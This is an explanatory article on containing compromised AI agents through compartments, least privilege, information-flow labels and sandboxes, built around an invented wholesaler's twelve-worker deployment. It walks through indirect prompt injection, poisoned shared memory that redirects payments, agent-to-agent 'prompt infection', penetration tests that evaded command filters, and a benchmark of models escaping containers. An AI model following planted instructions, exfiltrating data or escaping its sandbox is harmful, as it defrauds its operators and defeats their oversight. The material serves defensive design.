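# Containing a Compromised AI Agent: Sealed Teams, Sandboxes and Limits on Outbound Traffic

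## Why one compromised agent can endanger the rest

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a file reader, a code interpreter or a web browser. It reads a task, then repeatedly calls a tool, takes in the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gives up. Companies now run agents in groups. An orchestrator agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to worker agents and collects their results. This suits office work, where answering a single customer may involve an inbox, a database and a payment system, but it also means a fault in one worker can spread to the others.

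An attacker can compromise an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the agent will read during its work, such as an e-mail, a shared file or a web page. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that this happens because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes), with nothing at the source to separate them. Older systems had the same problem and solved much of it. Processors can mark a region of memory as data, so that nothing stored there will run as code. Databases accept "prepared statements", in which a customer's input can fill a slot in a query but cannot rewrite it. Developers have tried something similar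 for language models by putting markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

### One e-mail in a flat deployment

Consider an invented firm, a wholesaler, that runs twelve workers under one orchestrator.

| Workers | Job | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Three e-mail workers | Answer messages from outside | The inbox, order status, a way to send replies |
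| Three records workers | Look up customer records | Read access to the customer database |
| Three payments workers | Prepare payments for a clerk to release | Supplier accounts and the payment queue |
| Three coding workers | Write and test the firm's software | The code repository and a place to run tests |

The firm built the system in a hurry. All twelve workers log in to everything with the same service account (an account for software rather than a person), read and write the same memory, and can open any internet address. A deployment like this is flat, meaning it has no internal boundaries.

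Suppose an e-mail worker opens a message that looks like a supplier's query about an unpaid invoice but also contains instructions for any AI system that reads it. If the worker follows them, it becomes an injected worker, one that is following an attacker's planted instructions. It doesn't have to break into anything, because the service account already lets it read every record in the customer database, even though it needs none of them to answer suppliers. It can then send the records out over the open internet connection.

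The attack can also spread through the shared memory. The injected worker saves a false note that the supplier has new bank details. The next day a payments worker, which never saw the e-mail, loads the note with the rest of the memory and prepares a payment to the attacker's account. The clerk sees a familiar supplier and a plausible amount. A coding worker might load another false note and write it into the firm's software. The orchestrator also receives the e-mail worker's report on the morning's messages and may hand parts of it to other workers as new tasks.

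Deleting the e-mail that carried an injection achieves little once the injection is in the agent's persistent memory. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that such an injection loads again each time the agent starts. ChatGPT's macOS app had a flaw of this type. Text in an untrusted document or website could put instructions into the app's "Memories" feature, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the failure to missing boundaries around the model: the memory accepted text from an untrusted source, and the app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't require it.

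The wholesaler's logs wouldn't help much either, because the database was accessed with the right account and password. Anthropic's engineers observe that once poisoned content has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The usual name for the second quantity is the blast radius: everything that an attacker can read, change or send out after compromising one component. As a rough equation,

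expected loss = probability of a compromise × damage from a compromise.

In the flat deployment, the damage term is the same for every worker because every worker can reach everything. Even an e-mail worker that only tells people when their parcels will arrive could, if compromised, damage any part of the firm.

Reducing the probability of a compromise and limiting the damage it can do take different work. Better training and input filters lower the probability, but an injection that gets past them can still do as much damage as before. Anthropic reports that its progress has lowered the probability, while the potential damage has grown because more capable agents get more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

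There is a reasonable case for concentrating on making attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep trying. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering time and make agents slower and less useful. For example, an e-mail worker that cannot see order status cannot tell a customer where the order is. However, Anthropic estimates that attacks on one of its models succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, and a public inbox sets no limit on attempts. Asking a person to approve every action also has a weakness. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

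The position paper goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. It bases this on a long record of broken defences, first for image classifiers and then for language models, but offers no proof. The case for containment depends only on the weaker claim that some injections will succeed. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in thinking well of its models, accepts that protection inside the model will never be 100% effective.

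So the designer assumes that one of the twelve workers will eventually follow an attacker's instructions, and works out in advance what that worker could reach. Limits set outside the model also work no matter what causes the agent to misbehave. If a password never enters the environment where an agent runs, the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt starts with an attacker, a careless user or an unusual method the model chose for finishing a task.

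### What network security contributes

Network engineers faced a version of this problem well before anyone deployed agents. Organisations used to put a strong firewall at the edge of the network and trust almost everything behind it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that once attackers breach the perimeter, nothing hinders their lateral movement, meaning their progress from the first compromised system to others. The wholesaler has made the same mistake, and anyone in the world can write to its inbox.

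Segmentation, the traditional remedy, divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. How much it helps depends on the size of the zones. Rose and colleagues compare what they call an implicit trust zone to the area past an airport checkpoint, where all passengers are trusted equally. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to what happens beyond it, so they recommend making the zone as small as possible and placing the checkpoint close to whatever needs protecting.

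Zero trust follows from that advice. A zero trust system never trusts a request on the basis of its place in the network. It authenticates each request (establishes who is asking) and authorises it (decides whether that party may have what it asks for), and permission to use one resource does not extend to another. Zero trust builds on the older principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires. Rose and colleagues also tell designers to assume that an attacker is already inside, and containment rests on the same assumption about agents. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero trust systems from commercial products, so there is some practical experience with these principles.

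Segmentation becomes microsegmentation when each zone contains only a single workload or a small group of them. According to *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the technique limits lateral movement and makes each zone easier to monitor, but does not replace other defences. The guidance cites a 2022 White House budget office memorandum that requires federal agencies to isolate their environments so that an adversary who compromises one component "cannot easily move laterally within an organization".

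The closest precedent for a group of agents is an application made of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network to complete a request. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), NIST's supplement on such systems, combines two layers of rules. A network rule permits one range of addresses to call another on a given port. An identity rule is more exact. In the paper's example, Service 1 may call Service 2 on port 443, but only with GET, the web's command for reading, and only on the path "/public". Each service proves its identity with a short-lived cryptographic credential. Even the genuine Service 1 cannot write anything or read a different path.

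Suppose the wholesaler adopts this. Each worker gets its own identity, and the e-mail workers may only read order status and send replies. The planted e-mail can still compromise a worker, but the customer database and the payment queue now reject that worker's requests, and the shared memory no longer accepts notes from workers that read outside mail. The compromised worker can still misuse its permission to send replies. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the same limit applies to people, since an attacker who has a real human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open the employee database. In 2020 they also warned of a form of injection, in which an attacker might trick a software agent that manages network security into performing a task the attacker had no privilege to perform.

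### Where the comparison with microservices weakens

A microservice has fixed behaviour. An order-status service, for example, takes an order number and returns a status, regardless of what a customer types into the comment field. To make the service do something else, an attacker has to steal a credential or find a flaw in the software, and a programmer can repair the flaw. An agent's behaviour, however, depends on the text it reads, so an e-mail it reads effectively becomes part of its program.

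The usual way of writing the rules works less well for AI agents, because their calls change with their tasks. Chandramouli and Butcher note that organisations often don't know every call their services need to make. They suggest recording the requests that services make today and building the list of permitted requests from that record, a method they call "observe-and-lock-down". The method works because a service will mostly make the same calls tomorrow. An e-mail agent, by contrast, may confirm deliveries from Monday to Thursday and then have to assemble the paperwork for a complaint on Friday. A rule based on the first four days would block the honest task, while a rule loose enough for any task the firm might set would also allow much of what an attacker would want.

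*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* illustrates the difficulty by comparing agents with Android apps. An app's developer can choose its permissions from a list in advance because the app performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change during the work. According to the paper, turning such a description into exact, enforceable permissions, with some assurance that they match what the user meant, is an unsolved research problem. Monitoring is probably harder too. Rose and colleagues rely on systems that detect when an account departs from its normal pattern, but an agent with varied tasks has no narrowly defined normal pattern.

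Giving workers narrower jobs is part of the solution. A worker that only looks up orders by number is close to a microservice, so the firm can write a strict rule for it. But the firm gives up flexibility, which is much of the reason for using agents at all.

Even with narrow permissions, a compromised agent can attack other agents through the messages it sends them. Microservices mostly exchange data in set fields, but agents often exchange prose, any of which can work as an instruction to the agent that receives it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) treats injection through internal messages as a separate category, with a 31% success rate in its tests. A compromised agent can embed instructions in an ordinary-looking answer, or format its output like a system message so that the receiver gives it more weight. Filters on the firm's inbox never inspect this traffic. The paper also cites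 a 2024 demonstration by Lee and Tiwari in which the instructions replicated themselves, so that one compromised agent could pass them to every agent it communicated with.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls injection from inside the system "prompt infection." It finds the danger particularly high in systems built on A2A, a protocol that lets agents message one another without a central orchestrator, because nothing in these systems validates the messages.

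Zero trust depends heavily on authentication, which is less useful between agents than between microservices. A payments worker can verify cryptographically that a message came from the e-mail worker, but the check will succeed even if the e-mail worker has been compromised. According to the position paper, authentication establishes a message's origin, not its safety or correctness. An attacker who has taken over one agent may be able to compromise the next with only a well-worded message, without the flaw or abusable permission needed to move between microservices.

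Anthropic's engineers think that dividing work among agents can either reduce or increase the risk of injection. A worker that reads untrusted text and returns only structured facts, such as an order number and a date, keeps the raw text away from the agent that makes decisions. But if the receiving agent trusts a worker's output more than the original content because the output came from "us", the division opens a new route for injection. The wholesaler could instruct its payments workers to ignore any change of bank details in an outside e-mail, and still lose the money when the same change reaches them in an e-mail worker's summary.

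## Dividing agents into teams by data and function

The false bank details reached the wholesaler's payments workers because those workers shared a memory and an orchestrator with workers that read outside mail. One remedy is to divide the agents into compartments. A compartment is a team with its own data, credentials and network rules. Other teams can reach it only through gates, where a program or a person checks each message before it passes.

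Dividing workers by what they can reach is safer than dividing them by department, which would leave each e-mail worker with a stranger's message, private order data and a way to send that data out. The firm lists each worker's data, tools and sources of outside text, finds the combinations that would let an injection do serious harm, and splits each combination between workers. Then it gives every team its own identity, memory and storage.

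### Listing what each worker can reach

In the flat deployment every worker's entry would read "everything", so the list starts from what each job needs.

| Agents | Outside text they read | Private data or important systems | What they can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail workers | Messages from anyone | Inbox, order status | Replies to any address |
| Records workers | Delivery notes that customers typed themselves | Customer database | Nothing |
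| Payments workers | Suppliers' invoices | Supplier accounts | Entries in the payment queue |
| Coding workers | Web pages, downloaded software | Code repository | The firm's software, requests to websites |
| Orchestrator | Reports that may repeat any of the above | Whatever the reports contain | Tasks for any worker |

Outside text turns up in unexpected places. The records workers never open e-mail, but an attacker with a customer account could still reach them by putting instructions in a delivery note.

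The list should also record what each tool can do, because a tool's name may not make this clear. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw involving GitHub's official connector for agents. The connector could read issues (reports that anyone can file on a public project), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could carry the private code out. Listing it only as "GitHub access" would have hidden the problem. Data can also leave by many routes besides e-mail. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out in it, even if the request only loads an image.

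### Combinations that make an injection dangerous

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the combination of three capabilities in one agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can make it fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

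A fair amount of experience supports the idea. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A firm that assembles its own set of tools can't count on a vendor for such a fix, because it creates the combination itself.

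The trifecta doesn't cover the wholesaler's payment fraud, in which the attacker profits from a changed payment and no private data has to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last capability to include this case. Until researchers can detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
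- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter a file, a record or a setting, for example) or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or another reliable check.

The wholesaler's e-mail workers have all three. Meta proposes three fixes for a similar imaginary assistant, Email-Bot. The firm could accept mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), but most of its customers are strangers. It could remove access to private data (leaving A and C), but then the workers couldn't answer questions about orders. Or it could let them write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B). Restricting recipients wouldn't work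 here, because the person waiting for the reply may be the attacker. A clerk would therefore have to check every draft, and would probably read them less carefully by the end of the week, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts.

An agent may also change configuration during a session if it does so in a safe order. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to anything private, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web text, including any instructions in it, stays in the context window.

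Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much to its user, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends largely on deciding which systems are sensitive. For example, the wholesaler's code repository holds few secrets, but a change to it could alter every invoice the firm sends.

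Meta modeled its rule on one for browser engineers. *The Rule Of 2*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, limits code to two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser team can comply by rewriting code in a safer language. Language models have no equivalent fix, so on a strict reading an agent always has one of the three properties and may add outside text or high privilege, but not both. Meta's version is more lenient and allows both if the agent can't change or send anything.

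The Rule of Two doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta counts as a lower-consequence outcome. This is reasonable when a person reads the response, but it is riskier at the wholesaler, where another agent may act on it. So the firm also has to apply the rule to whatever passes between workers. A payments worker that never sees an invoice still has property A if it receives a free-text summary of one.

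### Splitting the wholesaler's workers

One way to divide the twelve workers is to move most of the reading of outside text into teams that can do little else.

| Team | Workers | Properties | What its login allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 3 | A | Read one message or invoice at a time and return fixed fields, such as an order number |
| Replies | 1 | B, C | Read order status and write to the address stored with the order |
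| Records | 3 | A, B | Read the customer database |
| Payments | 2 | B, C | Read supplier accounts and add to the payment queue |
| Research | 1 | A, C | Browse the web, with no access to the firm's data |
| Coding | 2 | B, C | Change and test the firm's software, with no access to the web |

The intake team takes two of the old e-mail workers and one payments worker, and starts a fresh session for each document. If the planted e-mail compromises an intake worker, that worker can't read any database or write to the attacker. It can still return the wrong order number or invoice amount, but it can't change a supplier's bank details, because the payments workers take those only from the supplier accounts, and a clerk handles any request to change them.

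This arrangement is less convenient for the firm. A person has to handle any complaint that doesn't fit the fixed fields, and a coding worker that needs documentation has to request it from the research worker. The reply contains text from outside the firm, so the gate between those two teams needs as much care as the inbox.

These divisions achieve nothing if all six teams still log in with the same service account. *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends giving each type of agent its own service accounts, with no shared credentials, and its own database or section of a database, encrypted with its own key. Caches and temporary files should also be separate, since one agent can leave data there for another to read. FINOS also recommends a matrix that states which types of agent may communicate, and filters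 that let through only authorised types of data. In the wholesaler's matrix, most pairs of agent types would not be allowed to communicate.

A separate login only partly determines what an agent should be allowed to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. For example, the replies worker's login can read the status of any order, but a request from one customer should give it access only to that customer's orders.

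Memory, like credentials, should be separated between teams. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agent security, conclude that network structure, routing rules and memory sharing determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. The damage is also harder to undo once agents share memory. The survey suggests that partitioned memory and separated privileges may be more durable than prompt filters alone, though it presents this as a direction in the research and not as a measured result.

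Official and industry guidance differs on how small a compartment should be. CISA's microsegmentation can isolate a single worker, whereas FINOS mostly separates agents by type, which would let the three intake workers share an account and a data store. Sharing costs less to run, but an injection in one intake worker could then reach the other two through the shared store. FINOS also tells firms to classify agents by data sensitivity and privilege, but it doesn't name combinations that a single agent must never have. The Rule of Two does, so a firm could use it to decide how to divide its agents and use the FINOS list to check that the division is complete.

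### Secrecy levels and conflicts of interest

The Rule of Two treats all private data alike. The records and payments teams both have property B, and nothing in the rule stops either from reading the other's files. Military computing has had a more exact scheme since the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave every program and file a security level made up of a classification, which ranks secrecy, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program may read a file only if its level dominates the file's.

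A rule for reading isn't enough, because a program could read a secret file and copy it into a public one. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later report in the same series, refines a rule for writing called the star property. If a program can read one file and write to another at the same time, the level of the file it writes to must dominate the level of the file it reads. Bell shows that this gives a program with write access a single current level, which fits between everything it reads and everything it adds to:

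level of data read ≤ current level ≤ level of data appended to.

"Appending" means adding to a file without being able to read it. Suppose the wholesaler classes its data as public, internal or confidential. The records workers have the level "confidential, customers" and the payments workers have "confidential, suppliers". Neither level dominates the other, so neither team can read the other's files, even though both hold confidential data. A records worker also can't write to an outgoing e-mail, because the e-mail is public. Both restrictions hold even after an injection, since they don't depend on what the worker is trying to do.

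The scheme protects secrets but doesn't stop false information from spreading. Data may flow upwards, so an e-mail worker at a low level could add false bank details to a confidential supplier file without breaking either rule. To prevent this, the firm needs a second set of levels, based on trustworthiness, in which data may flow downwards but not upwards. A worker that has read untrusted text then may not write to anything that more trusted workers rely on.

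The star property also forbids some useful work. The replies worker reads internal data and writes to customers, which is a flow from a higher level to a lower one. Bell exempts a program from the property as a "trusted subject" only if someone has demonstrated that it won't commit the kind of breach the property is meant to prevent. An agent seems unlikely to pass that test while text it reads can change its behaviour. A short conventional program or a clerk checking each reply might pass.

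Someone also has to control changes to the levels. McLean (1987) observed that the Bell–LaPadula model allows a file's level to change while a program is using it, and thought that a model without such changes would be too confining. For agents, this means the levels must be stored where no worker can edit them. A worker that could reclassify the customer database as public could then send it out without breaking either rule.

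Some data is dangerous only when combined with other data of the same kind. The Brewer–Nash rule, also known as the Chinese Wall, comes from finance, where one adviser may have competing clients. It groups companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies, and lets each adviser see the data of at most one company in each class. An adviser can choose any bank at first, but after opening Bank A's files can never open Bank B's. The same adviser may still choose any one oil company.

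The wholesaler might apply this to two supermarket chains that buy from it on different confidential terms. Once a worker has read one chain's terms, it shouldn't prepare a quotation for the other. The rule is easier to apply to agents than to people, who can't forget what they have read. An agent can safely work for the other chain if it starts a fresh session with an empty memory. But if both sessions load the same persistent memory, the first chain's terms could leak into the second session.

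A worker that knows the first chain's terms might also leak them by saving them in a general sales file, where a worker serving the second chain would find them. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, notes that the original model handled such indirect flows very strictly, allowing write access to only one object and only early in the system's life. Kessler's alternative lets the conflict classes change as the system runs and adds walls as needed. Both versions need a record of what each worker has read.

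### Labels and label creep

That record can take the form of labels, which show how sensitive or trustworthy each piece of data is and travel with it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, the lowest label at least as strict as both. If the two labels are low and high, for example, their join is high. An agent that reads secret data is therefore labelled secret itself, and so is everything it produces afterwards, whether or not the secret influenced it. Over time the strict labels spread until most of the work counts as sensitive, a problem known as label creep.

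Suppose a customer asks when a late order will arrive. Answering takes five tool calls, and only the customer record has a high label.

| Call | What it uses | One worker makes every call | A records worker makes call 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Order status | Low | Low |
| 2. Fetch the delivery postcode | Customer record | High | High |
| 3. Check delivery days | The firm's copy of the carrier's timetable | High | Low |
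| 4. Work out the new date | Results of calls 1 and 3 | High | Low |
| 5. Send the reply | Results of calls 2 and 4 | High | High |

A single worker makes four of the five calls with a high label, although calls 3 and 4 don't involve the customer record. If a records worker fetches the postcode and passes it on just before the reply, only two calls are high. A single worker could get the same result by leaving call 2 until after call 4, but agents choose their steps as they go. In either case the reply has a high label, and a strict policy would block it. Someone has to decide that customers may see their own postcodes and lower the label, a step called declassification.

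### How the layout of a system affects label creep

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that tracks how labels spread to study how far the arrangement of agents can limit label creep before declassification becomes necessary. The simulator contains no language model and no attacks, so the results concern the burden of enforcing labels, not how well labels stop an attacker.

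Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others. The simulator randomly assigned the calls to five agents and sampled up to 10,000 combinations of call order and message delivery for each task, or about ten million runs per layout. Labels could never be lowered, so any agent that handled a high-label message kept the high label, even if it only passed the message on.

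The researchers compared ten layouts. In a full mesh every agent can message every other, and in a ring each agent has two neighbours. A star sends every message through an orchestrator, while a hierarchy uses two managers under a supervisor. Five more layouts had random links, and an ideal layout, redrawn for each task, had exactly the links that the task needed. Two quantities measured the cost:

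utility loss = number of high-sensitivity tool calls ÷ total number of tool calls

excess loss = utility loss in a given layout − utility loss in the ideal layout

By this measure, the five-call task above has a utility loss of 0.8 with one worker and 0.4 with two. The measure is a rough proxy, since a lenient policy may still allow a call made with a high label.

With four sensitive calls in each task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh did as well as the ideal layout. These differences are modest compared with the 20% loss that no layout can remove, which comes from the four sensitive calls out of 20 before any label has spread. When Gregory and colleagues varied the length of tasks from 4 to 20 calls, with one sensitive call in each task, excess loss grew with task length in the layouts that lacked some of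 the direct links a task needed.

Across the nine fixed layouts, utility loss had a rank correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible links that exist, so sparser layouts tended to lose more utility. Nine layouts is a small sample, and the result follows largely from how the simulator works. In a sparse layout, more messages pass through intermediaries, and each intermediary can pick up a label and pass it on. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to route everything through a few central agents.

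Gregory and colleagues use the number of links between agents as a measure of how much there is to monitor. A full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20. A star needs only one link per worker, so it has 5 and 20. When they raised the number of agents from 5 to 20, utility loss fell because the work was spread over more separate contexts, but the number of links rose, and rose steeply in the mesh. An injected worker in a mesh could also write directly to every other agent, a drawback the simulation leaves out.

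As a compromise, the researchers suggest sparser random networks. They calculate that a network in which each link has a 30% chance of existing would need, on average, 70% fewer links than a mesh. That average includes networks in which some agents can't reach others, which the experiments left out. The five-agent network they tested at this setting had only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

Utility loss fell in every layout when the simulator assigned the sensitive calls to particular agents instead of scattering them. Excess loss rose in the layouts that fell short of the ideal, because the ideal layout improved even more. This supports keeping the wholesaler's customer database within one team, and suggests that doing so helps most when that team has direct links to the teams that need its answers.

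Connecting each of the firm's twelve workers to every other would take 66 links. The six-team plan has at most eight links inside teams, and four gates handle the regular traffic between teams: intake to replies, intake to payments, records to replies, and research to coding. Four gates are few enough that the firm can write a separate rule for each.

### The orchestrator as the point where compartments meet

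The plan so far leaves out the orchestrator. If it collects every team's results, as it did in the flat deployment, it reads text from outside, sees data from the customer database and the supplier accounts, and directs every team. It then has all three properties of the Rule of Two, even though no team has all three.

The orchestrator also spreads labels. Suppose it relays a customer's postcode from the records team to the replies team and then passes a harmless test result to the coding team. Under the simulator's rules, the test result arrives with a high label, and so does everything the orchestrator relays from then on. The simulator measures one task at a time, but an orchestrator with persistent memory would also carry the label into the next job.

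The firm can keep most of the content away from the orchestrator. The orchestrator assigns jobs by reference number and is told only whether each step succeeded, while the content passes directly between teams through the gates. Where the steps never change, as with a routine invoice, an ordinary program can assign the jobs. For other jobs, the firm can start a new orchestrator with an empty memory each time, so that no label or planted instruction carries over to the next job. An orchestrator with so little information will plan less well, and some jobs will need a person to decide what happens next.

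Monitoring can also bring messages from separate teams together in one place. FINOS suggests that in large systems, where people can't keep up with the traffic between agents, specialised agents could watch the others and review their logs. Such a monitoring agent reads messages from every team, including any text an attacker has planted in them, so it needs its own compartment and permission to do little more than raise an alarm.

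## Running each worker in a sandbox

Separate logins do little to protect two workers that run on the same computer under the same user account. If one of the wholesaler's coding workers installs a software package containing an attacker's program, that program can read every file the account can read, including other workers' files and any saved passwords. A sandbox prevents this by limiting which files, processes and networks a program can reach. An injected worker may run any program the attacker supplies, so the firm has to treat all code its workers run as hostile.

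### Two products with weak isolation

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) that their team at IBM ran on proprietary agent products in 2025.

The first product read bug reports on GitHub and proposed repairs. It could run terminal commands, which its developers had restricted with a list of approved commands and a list of banned options, but the filter only compared text with fixed patterns. Two of the approved utilities, one for editing text and one for finding files, have little-known features that start other commands, and the testers used these to run any command they wanted. They then opened a connection from the product's container to their own server. The container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories, so a malicious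 report filed on one project could expose the code of another.

The developers had relied partly on human approval. In their view, a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant consented to everything the assistant then did. But GitHub's formatting lets a writer hide text from the displayed page, and the assistant read the raw version, so the user could approve a report without seeing the hidden instructions in it.

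The second product let customers build their own agents, with a Python interpreter and custom tools. The testers found no limits on outbound connections and very little filtering of programs' requests to the operating system. The container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also persisted from one container to the next, so one customer might find another's files.

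Two tests are a small sample, and the testers had access to the first product's code, although they think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same without it. The faults were ordinary. The developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure safe enough for conventional applications would also be safe enough for agents, and the infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

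NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives a general reason why command filters fail. An application can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control the processes that command then starts. Operating system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, no matter what started it.

### What each layer stops

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Other programs can't open a file or a network connection directly, so they send the kernel a request called a system call. The main types of sandbox differ in what stands between a worker's system calls and the kernel of the host, the computer running the sandbox.

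The lightest type of sandbox restricts an ordinary process. On Linux, seccomp blocks or intercepts chosen system calls, Landlock limits the files and folders a process can touch, and bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the system. Seatbelt enforces similar policies on macOS. These tools work well together. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents, uses seccomp to catch each attempt to open a network connection and pass it to a supervisor, and Landlock to limit which files the agent can access.

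A container goes further and gives a program its own files, processes and network connections, packaged with the software it needs. But all containers on a host use the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container affects them all. A container is therefore not necessarily stronger than a process restriction. *SideKernel* (2026) leaves open how Seatbelt ranks against other methods, because Seatbelt shares the kernel but also enforces a policy inside it.

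gVisor puts a second kernel between the worker and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the worker's system calls and passes on only what it has to. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% on reading files in sequence. The delay on connections hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The cost could matter more to the wholesaler's coding workers, because tools that build software read many files and sometimes depend on exact details of the real kernel.

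A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. A microVM is a VM with most of the simulated devices removed, which leaves fewer places for flaws. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known example, and several companies that rent out sandboxes for agents build on it.

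| Layer | What it stops | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Use of forbidden files, system calls and networks | The kernel | Lowest |
| Container | Access to other programs' files and processes | The kernel | Higher, since the system must prepare a software image |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | The kernel, behind gVisor's own | A container's, with slower file access afterwards |
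| MicroVM | Direct system calls to the host's kernel | Hardware, the monitor and a few simulated devices | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Full VM | The same as a microVM | Hardware, the monitor and many simulated devices | Highest, since a full operating system has to boot |

How much start-up time matters depends on how often the firm starts a sandbox. If a microVM boots in 200 milliseconds, booting one for a 50-millisecond Python script takes four times as long as running the script, while booting one for a task with twenty one-second model calls adds only 1% to the task's running time. *Sandlock* (2026) uses process restrictions for short scripts, intended to start in under 10 milliseconds. A firm could also start one microVM per task and use process restrictions to confine each script inside it.

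Layering also helps because a VM keeps a worker away from the host but doesn't stop it from misusing data and connections inside the VM. Red Hat (2026) therefore tests a setup that applies OpenShell's rules on files and connections inside a microVM created by Kata, software that runs each container in its own small VM.

Some sandbox restrictions don't stop a program that ignores them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of a company that sells development environments, describes a proposed scale for the strength of each part of a sandbox. A score of 0 means no enforcement. A score of 1 is for a limit that the confined program can ignore, such as a setting that asks programs to send their traffic through a proxy. A score of 2 is for software that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure, and 3 is for limits that the kernel enforces irreversibly.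 The highest score, 4, is for structural limits. The scale is still under review, but asking how each part scores tells a buyer more than asking whether a product "has a sandbox".

### Tests with capable models

For most of the history of these tools, an attacker needed considerable skill to escape from one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models now have that skill. In its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, a model runs in a container with instructions to escape and read a file on the host. The host is itself a VM, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

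Each of the 18 scenarios contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Six involve the kernel, eight involve the programs that run containers, and four involve Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Experts rated the scenarios' difficulty from 1 to 5, and those at levels 1 and 2 would take a security professional less than half an hour. Each model had five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

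In the first results, from March 2026, the large models did well on levels 1 and 2. They exploited containers that had full administrative privileges, could write to the host's folders, or could send commands to Docker, the program that controls the containers. At level 3, which requires knowledge of a particular flaw or several steps in sequence, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved any task at levels 4 and 5, which included complex kernel flaws. Many attempts cost about a dollar, and success rates rose with the token budget.

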